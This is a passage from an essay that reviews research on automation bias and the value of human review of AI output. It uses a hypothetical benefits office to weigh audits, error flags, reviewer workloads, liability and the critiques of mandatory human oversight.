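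The experiment had limits. The clinicians looked for one injury, saw no patients and spent an average of 9.4 seconds on each scan with AI help. Some of the researchers worked for an AI company or held a patent on the model. A few of the 132 cases may also reflect ordinary inconsistency, since people sometimes change their minds when they read the same scan twice, even without AI help.

### Other experiments with images

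The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had a much worse result. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

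These figures show how badly trust can be misplaced, but they do not predict what happens in a clinic. No real AI was involved, and users would probably soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Results on images are also hard to apply to written summaries. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion has the image in front of her and is limited mostly by her skill. A caseworker needs little skill to see that a letter announces a closure, but she has to open the letter first. She also has to check perhaps 40 statements in a summary instead of one rating.

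### Reviewing what a language model has written

Researchers have run a few experiments in which professionals worked with language-model output that contained planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI literacy training. They worked through six fictitious cases and were free to consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% consulted. Physicians whose suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those whose suggestions were error-free.

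In a test closer to office work, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. The doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

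*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food assistance, but do not decide the claims, from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

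The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers reached 76% with the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, and 57% with the least accurate. Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, because the questions were hard and caseworkers often did not know the answers.

Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy, though, even on easy questions, where it fell from 75% without a suggestion to about 30% with a wrong one. Only four easy questions entered this comparison, so the exact figure is uncertain. The caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was never wrong answered only 65% correctly, although copying it would have given them 100%. Caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04).

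The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use outside tools, so they could not look up the rule and had to judge the chatbot's answer by their own knowledge and by how plausible it seemed. A caseworker in the benefits office who can open the employer's letter is in a much better position to judge an answer.

There seem to be no comparable trials of lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, but as with Charlotin's database, nobody knows how many other filings lawyers corrected in time.

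#### Evidence from real work

Field studies avoid the artificial setting, but researchers have to find the errors themselves. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records. The model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and clinicians let 67 of those recommendations, more than half, into the final record. Its advice also led clinicians to completely remove a risk in their own first notes in 118 encounters.

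A randomised trial in cardiology was more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists who worked with the model identified most of them, and made fewer errors overall than without it. But the 6.5% comes from cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucination that fooled all of them. They described many of those they noticed as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

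Clinicians may miss many of the errors in AI-written notes. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in the higher figure, and some of the extra errors may be trivial. But if clinicians do miss that many errors, any hallucination rate based on their reports is too low.

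*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted the model's text by comparing the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which is evidence against wholesale copying. It is only weak evidence about whether doctors catch errors, because one false sentence copied into one note in a hundred would hardly change the statistics.

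### Worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gap was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

This finding rests on a demanding comparison, so it is less damning than it sounds. The same analysis found that people with AI did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. People with AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The table gives accuracy in two of the experiments discussed in the analysis, on hotel reviews and birds, followed by the knee scans and the benefits questions.

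| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Diagnosing knee ligaments | 91% | 87% | 96% |
| Benefits questions, weak chatbot | 53–73% | 49% | 57% |
| Benefits questions, strong chatbot | 96–100% | 49% | 76% |

People judging the hotel reviews would have done better to accept every AI answer, but on the birds, people and AI together beat either alone. Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining the two brought a gain over the better one alone when that was the people, and a loss when it was the AI. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

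The losses were in tasks where people had to choose between options. Combinations did better in tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, and the average gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved language models like today's. But their results are consistent with a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found, according to Medical Economics, that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

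The benefits office can still have good reason to keep the caseworker once the software becomes more accurate than she is. In most of these experiments, the person and the AI had the same information. A caseworker who reads the file can see a page that the scanner missed, which gives her information that even a very good model lacks. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. If her review prevents ten wrongful refusals but introduces 15 misspelt street names, it lowers accuracy but is still worth doing.

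### Poor review and useless review

Many of these results show that reviewers miss errors. Review can still reduce the number of errors that get through, although people sometimes cite these results as proof that it is pointless. If the doctors in Biro's study caught a third of the faulty drafts, a third fewer faulty replies would reach patients, provided the doctors did not add mistakes of their own.

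Showing that review adds nothing requires comparing the same output with and without review. The knee experiment allows this comparison, and review more than halved the errors. Research on medical notes produced by speech recognition software allows it too. *For the record*, a review of voice technology that drafts clinical notes from consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Language models did not draft these notes, however, and reviewers can spot a garbled word much more easily than a false statement that reads fluently.

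The benefits experiment with the strong chatbots is the clearest case of human review failing. The chatbots were wrong in at most 4% of their answers, but the caseworkers who used them were wrong in 24%, so their review added errors. They also seldom noticed when the chatbot was wrong. In a question-by-question comparison, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 18.5% of the time, against 38% for those who saw none.

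There is good evidence that human review can be useless or harmful when the reviewer has less information than the machine and cannot look anything up, but none that it is useless when the reviewer has the source, the time to read it and a question with a definite answer. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, in which officials check summaries with planted errors against real files under a normal workload.

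### Why reviewers miss errors

Rare errors are harder to find than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find a target stop looking sooner. This suggests that reviewers do better in trials with many planted errors than they would where errors are rare. A caseworker who encounters a false resignation once in a hundred files may do worse than doctors who encountered an error every few drafts.

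Time pressure probably matters as well, though the trials of language models have seldom varied it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, found that the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people verified the AI's output. Verification takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A 60-page file with no page references is very hard to verify.

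Many writers attribute missed errors to fluent wording, which can make a summary look as if it doesn't need checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. Researchers could test it by showing two groups of reviewers the same errors, in polished prose for one group and in rough notes for the other.

The evidence is better for anchoring, the tendency of a person's judgement to move toward the first answer she sees. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which people deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Physicians did this as well as lay people, and the effect was particularly strong when the model's explanation came first. With the summary version of the benefits software, the caseworker likewise reads the summary first,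 and may or may not then read the file.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to catch errors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists in Poland who had started to use AI to find growths in the bowel. When they worked without the AI, the share of procedures in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so another change between the two periods may explain the drop. Caseworkers could plausibly lose skill too, although reading a letter is a harder skill to lose than recognising a growth.

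An office also cannot count on experience to correct misplaced trust. DHInsights reports experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which doctors were no better than lay people at noticing an AI's classification errors, even when shown evidence that the patients had not recovered. A caseworker gets less feedback than the participants did. If the office wrongly refuses an applicant who never appeals, the caseworker will assume the case went well.

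Reviewers may miss errors mainly because they lack independent access to the facts. A caseworker who cannot open the employer's letter can only judge whether the summary is plausible. Lack of access is also the easiest cause to fix, because the office already has the letter.

### Which remedies help

Training is the most common proposal, and the AI Act relies on it along with awareness of automation bias. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that training people about automation bias in a simulated flight task made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but no less likely to overlook a problem it had failed to report. In the benefits office, reviewers with this training would accept fewer false resignations but overlook just as many missing letters. The 44 physicians had 20 hours of training, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The knee clinicians had seen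 examples of wrong AI diagnoses and been warned not to rely on the system completely. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat, but it did not eliminate the errors.

Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people better than knowledge of AI. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions more often than the beginners did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that among 20 radiology residents, those further along in their medical training were much less prone to automation bias, though the sample is too small to say by how much. An office that gives the AI summaries mainly to its newest caseworkers would be relying on the people least able to check them.

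Explanations of a model's predictions have done little to help reviewers catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a deliberately biased image model, which cut their accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. When the model's predictions came with explanations, the loss was still about nine points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. With a normal model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by more than four points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

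Unlike an explanation, a link to the source page lets the reviewer check the claim itself rather than the argument for it. Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers verbatim quotations from policy documents and are testing whether this improves accuracy. They also warn that quotations help only people with the time and motivation to read them. In their trial, almost 37% of caseworkers failed a check on whether they were paying close attention to the instructions.

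One good trial supports confidence displays. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 physicians trained in AI, who assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

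The group saw both parts of the display, so it is not certain which part helped. The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families, which made it a second check rather than a measure of ChatGPT's own confidence. The knee experiment displayed the system's own confidence in colour, and clinicians followed wrong diagnoses most often in a range where the display showed 25%. A display based on the benefits model's own confidence would also show green for any falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

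Another option is to withhold the AI's answer where it is more likely to mislead than to help. The knee researchers estimated that hiding 16 of the 200 diagnoses would have cut the misleading cases from 132 to 77, but would also have lost 27 corrections. Total mistakes would have fallen much less, from 290 to 265. They calculated this from the same data they used to choose the 16, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a later simulation, found that withholding helps when the person is better than the AI, but that showing everything is preferable when the AI is better.

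#### Judging before seeing the answer

If anchoring is the problem, reviewers could form their own view before seeing the AI's. In experiments that Columbia DBMI describes, people deferred less to the AI when they saw its recommendation second. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs that make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asks for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least.

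The other objection is that a caseworker who reads the whole file before opening the summary saves no time, so the office may see little reason to have bought the software. People can also become attached to their first answer and reject a correct summary, which the caseworkers in Los Angeles often did even without this step. A sensible compromise is to ask for an independent judgement only on the fact that decides the claim, such as why the job ended.

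#### Planted test cases

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and a benefits office could insert false sentences into summaries in the same way. This would make errors less rare and let the office measure how many its caseworkers catch. In later search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again.

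Nobody seems to have tested planted errors in a trial with language-model summaries. They would help the office measure how many errors caseworkers catch, even if they did not improve anyone's attention. If caseworkers caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the office could be fairly confident that their catch rate was between 30% and 50% for errors of that kind. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and caseworkers may learn to recognise the style of whoever writes them. The office must also remove every planted sentence before anyone decides the claim, and it cannot take this step for granted, since the uncorrected draft in *JMOR* reached the court.

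#### A second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more errors than one if they work independently. But in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong computer instructions and to miss problems the computer had not reported. Each member may have assumed that the other was watching. A second caseworker who sees the first one's approval would be in the same position, so the office should give her the file without that approval.

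Software can be the second reviewer instead. Liu and colleagues tested language models as checkers of legal citations on 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search step by step, but judging by its overall score, more than half of its flags were probably false alarms. Its detection rate was higher than that of the doctors who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, though the tasks were different. A lawyer would still have to go through the flags.

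Omissions may be particularly hard for people to spot, as *For the record* notes, and software reviewers are also poor at detecting them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared AI-written medical notes with versions that lacked an important fact. A standard checker ranked the complete note above the incomplete one only slightly more often than chance, but was much better at detecting false content. Results improved when software first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The best method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The benefits software could list the facts in the file in the same way, so that the caseworker can see "letter from employer announcing closure" on the list and that the summary doesn't mention it.

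## What remains when both controls are combined

An office that uses both an automatic check and human review will still rely on some false summaries. The number depends on how well each control works and on whether the check makes reviewers less careful.

The benefits office produces 10,000 summaries in half a year. Of these, 500 contain a material falsehood, meaning one that could change the decision, and 9,500 are sound. An automatic check flags 70% of the faulty summaries (350) and 10% of the sound ones (950), for a total of 1,300. Of the 8,700 unflagged summaries, 150 are faulty.

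Caseworkers find the falsehood in 90% of the flagged faulty summaries and 50% of the unflagged ones, because the flag tells them where to look. If they read every file, they miss 35 flagged errors and 75 unflagged ones, so 110 remain. If they read only the flagged files, they miss the same 35 flagged errors and all 150 unflagged ones, so 185 remain.

But caseworkers may treat a missing flag as a sign that the summary is correct. If trust in the check cuts their catch rate on unflagged files to 20%, they miss 120 of the errors in those files instead of 75, and 155 errors remain in total after they read every file. The table assumes 25 minutes per file and a 50% catch rate where there is no check.

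| Arrangement | Hours of reading | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No check, read everything | 4,170 | 250 |
| Check, read only flagged files | 540 | 185 |
| Check, read everything | 4,170 | 110 |
| Check, read everything, but trust the check too much | 4,170 | 155 |

With these figures, the check helps even when caseworkers trust it too much. It would do harm in an office whose caseworkers were already better at catching errors. If they caught 80% of all errors without a check, only 100 would remain, and a check that made them careless could raise that to 155.

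Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested how misplaced trust affects review, using an AI model as the reviewer. When the instructions gave the drafting model's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. Human reviewers may respond less sharply to an understated error rate.

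The example also assumes that caseworkers never introduce errors into correct summaries. If they did so in 1% of the 8,550 correct, unflagged summaries, they would create about 86 new errors, more than the 75 they catch by reading the unflagged files. Having the documents open should keep that rate well below 1%, but the office ought to measure it.

### What a clean audit proves

The office cannot see its 110 remaining errors. To estimate how many there are, it can have an expert check a random sample of finished cases against their files. As with the provider's tests before sale, finding no errors in *n* cases gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*.

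The rule comes from the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the error rate is *p*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ ln 20/*n*, or about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30.

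| Clean sample | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors possible in 10,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Finding no errors in a sample of 100 summaries is weak evidence that few errors remain. If 110 errors remain in 10,000 summaries, an audit of 100 will find none of them about one time in three, while an audit of 500 will miss them all about one time in 250.

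A small audit is more likely to find a failure when failures are common. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), 17 audits have a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure if a quarter of the audited items would fail. At the benefits office's failure rate of 1.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 417 audits.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the office chooses cases at random, that errors are independent of one another, and that the auditor recognises every error. A manager who picks tidy files learns nothing about the rest. If the auditor catches only half of the errors, the bound doubles, and a clean sample of 500 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. The result applies only to the software, staff and kinds of claim that the office sampled.

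The bound also applies to the average error rate across all files. If only 20 of the 500 sampled files are handwritten, the error rate for handwritten files could still be about 14%.

An office that audited only the flagged summaries, where most of the errors are, would greatly overestimate the overall error rate and learn nothing about the errors that the check missed. In the example, the model made a material error in 27% of the flagged summaries and 1.7% of the others, and the check missed 150 errors.

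*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling at random within each group and weighting each group's results by its size. The researchers tried this on exam questions, grouping a model's answers by its stated confidence. With 200 checked answers, the estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got larger samples, and by 4.6 when every group got the same number.

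Using an AI judge for some of the human checking saves little effort, because people first have to measure how often the judge is wrong. In tests, only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge needed fewer human checks than a plain random audit, even under idealised conditions.

### The argument for mandatory review

The case for requiring human review rests on four premises:

1. Serious errors survive the technical controls.
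2. Reviewers can detect those errors.
3. Reviewers have the time and authority to act on what they find.
4. The harm they prevent justifies the cost.

There is good evidence that errors survive, since every kind of control with published tests has let some through. But this could stop being true of a particular system. A provider with 3,000 clean audits could reasonably ask why a person must still read every file. The answer would depend on how much harm could come from the ten errors that might remain.

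The experiments with doctors and caseworkers suggest that reviewers' ability to detect errors depends heavily on whether they can see the source. Examining the output is no substitute for checking it against the source. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success varied a lot. A caseworker can make the same mistake by checking every date in a summary without opening the employer's letter.

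Evidence from ordinary workplaces is still limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

The employer decides how much time and authority reviewers have. If an office needs five full-time caseworkers to read every file but employs only two, they can spend ten minutes on each file. Reviews will probably be that short if the law requires them without also requiring enough staff.

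The problem with reading every file is the staff time it takes. Caseworkers spend about 1.7 hours on flagged files for each error they catch. On unflagged files they spend 48 hours per error, or about 120 if they trust the check too much. Spending 48 hours may be justified to prevent a wrongful refusal that would make a family lose its home, but not to prevent a small overpayment.

Lijo gives a formula for when checking pays. If a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, *R* minutes to repair it, and an undetected error costs *c* minutes of work later, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above

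κ/(*c* − *R*)

With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the threshold is 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below this threshold, an organisation needs to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

In the model behind this formula, a more accurate AI system saves time but does not reduce the errors that get through, as long as its error rate stays above the threshold. This is because a sensible reviewer checks better drafts less. Making the output easier to check does reduce those errors. If this is right, linking each sentence to its page could help applicants more than buying a better AI system.

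The formula also gives what may be the best reason to make review mandatory. The office pays for the checking, while the applicant bears most of the harm from an undetected error. An office that counts only its own losses will therefore set *c* too low and check too little.

The four premises support requiring caseworkers to read flagged files, but not every file regardless of what is at stake. A compromise is to also require them to read the unflagged files that would lead to a refusal. If those are a fifth of the unflagged files, reading them takes about 725 hours, compared with 3,625 hours for all unflagged files.

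### Does required review excuse bad software?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that mandatory review can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies justify adopting faulty systems by pointing to the person who supervises them.

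One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a software score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court relied on judges' discretion to correct the score's faults, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score has to change some sentences to improve sentencing and is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

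Austria's employment service is another example, closer to the benefits office. It praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out the algorithm's limits, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They think organisations use it to make systems sound safe without showing what the human achieves. They note that the EU's withdrawn proposal on AI liability did not cover systems in which a human played a role. This exclusion would have given companies a reason to name a human even if that person did nothing useful.

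Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, which weakens his case against reviewing summaries. A caseworker checking a summary can look up how a job ended, but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend, so she can compare the score only with her own judgement. Comparing a sentence with the page it came from is also easier than writing the summary, whereas Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

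His criticism of vague laws is also partly out of date. He found that none of the policies requiring "meaningful" oversight defined that word, but Colorado's new Act lists what a reviewer must do and know. The AI Act does not let providers of high-risk systems treat oversight as a substitute for better design.

The point about legitimising flawed systems still holds despite these replies. For example, the summarising software can be exempt from the high-risk duties because a caseworker is supposed to read the file, yet no one has to show that she catches any errors.

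Green adds that even perfect review cannot fix a system whose purpose is unjust. If an office used software to find pretexts for cutting off lawful payments, accurate summaries would only make it better at finding them.

### Who gets the blame

Review can also protect the organisation at the reviewer's expense. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who often had little control. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation.

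At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instrument the operators relied on gave misleading readings. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters.

When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking was off.

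Elish also discusses a case in which blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had passed before the press took up the story. This suggests that the more clearly an oversight law gives a caseworker the power to override the software, the more any error she misses will look like her fault.

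Elish relies on case histories, but experiments lend her some support. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues described mistakes at a bank to about 1,800 people in four studies, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026). Participants rated a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the employee's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the employee. They seemed to think the AI had less freedom to act otherwise.

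People can also blame the person who was harmed. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they had to move that share to someone else. In 27% to 73% of these cases, depending on how the figure is calculated, they moved some of it to the victim or to the person using the AI. An office could similarly blame an applicant for not correcting her own file.

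Both experiments used invented scenarios, and Elish acknowledges that perceived blame differs from legal liability. The benefits office, not the caseworker, is normally legally liable for a wrong decision. Some personal responsibility is also useful, because a reviewer who can never be at fault has less reason to open the letter. Even Green would not give operators complete immunity.

A fair employer would judge caseworkers against the error rate it planned for. In the example, 110 errors remain when everyone performs as expected. With five caseworkers, that is 22 false summaries each in half a year. If the office disciplined them for those 22, it would be punishing them for errors it had expected. It would have better grounds to act if its records showed that a caseworker had the time and the documents but repeatedly did not open the file.

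### Alternatives to reviewing everything

#### Proof before deployment

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to publish a justification, including experimental evidence that its staff can oversee the system and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject it. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

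Methods for the experimental part now exist. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluate the AI and its reviewers as one system. They choose the cheapest rule for sending cases to a person that meets a reliability target, then test it on new cases. They tried this with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records. Two systems had almost the same accuracy alone, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other only 29.6%. A system needs less review if its stated confidence separates its wrong answers from its right ones. The benefits office would need a far higher target, and the reliability of its result would depend on how accurate its figures for reviewers' performance are.

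*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method for deciding what the AI may release without review. Experts grade a set of pilot answers, and the method then picks the rule that automates the most work while keeping, with a chosen probability, the error rate among released answers below a chosen limit. In the example, 1.7% of the unflagged summaries are faulty, so an office that set the limit at 1% would have to make its check stricter before leaving those files unread.

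A fair test also compares these results with work done without the software, because caseworkers misread files too. If they misreported a decisive fact in 150 of 10,000 files before the office bought the software, the 110 errors left after reading every file would be an improvement, but the 185 left after reading only flagged files would be worse.

#### Sampled audits

Audits cost less than universal review and can continue for as long as the office uses the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and that organisations audit a sample of agreements. This is good advice, because a falsehood that a caseworker misses is recorded as an agreement.

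Audits do little for the individual applicant. A random audit of 500 summaries would find only five or six of the 110 remaining errors. The office would have to trace each error it found to its cause and look for other files with the same fault. Utah's prescribing pilot, which moves from full review to sampling, limits this problem by starting with treatments that seldom do lasting harm.

#### Provider liability

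Liability puts pressure on the company that can change the software, and it could also make claims about oversight more believable. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that a regulator can see whether an office assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether she could take over from the AI. A provider's promise to pay if she fails to do so is better evidence that she could, as long as courts will enforce it. The benefits office could ask for such a clause in its purchase contract.

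The applicant is in a weaker position because the EU's new product liability rules do not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same gap for customers who lose money through an AI agent. EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back separate AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, October 2026).

Where several parties are at fault, the law also has to decide how much each one owes. In discrimination cases, Colorado's new Act divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest going further by making each party that deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care liable for the victim's whole recoverable loss. An applicant could then collect the full amount from whichever party can pay, and the companies would have to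 settle the shares between themselves. This would help her only if the law recognised her loss.

#### Barring some uses

Green would ban uses that violate basic rights, such as predictive policing, rather than rely on human review, however accurate the software is. For other decisions, he asks how much individual judgement is needed and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, he would have people decide without it.

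For the benefits office, this could mean letting software extract employment dates but not assess whether an applicant has made reasonable efforts to find work. The office could also keep the version that summarizes files and reject the version that recommends refusals. With a ban, the office would lose the software's help, including faster payments to people who qualify. That loss is easier to accept for recommended refusals than for summaries, since a caseworker who is about to refuse a claim should be reading the file anyway.
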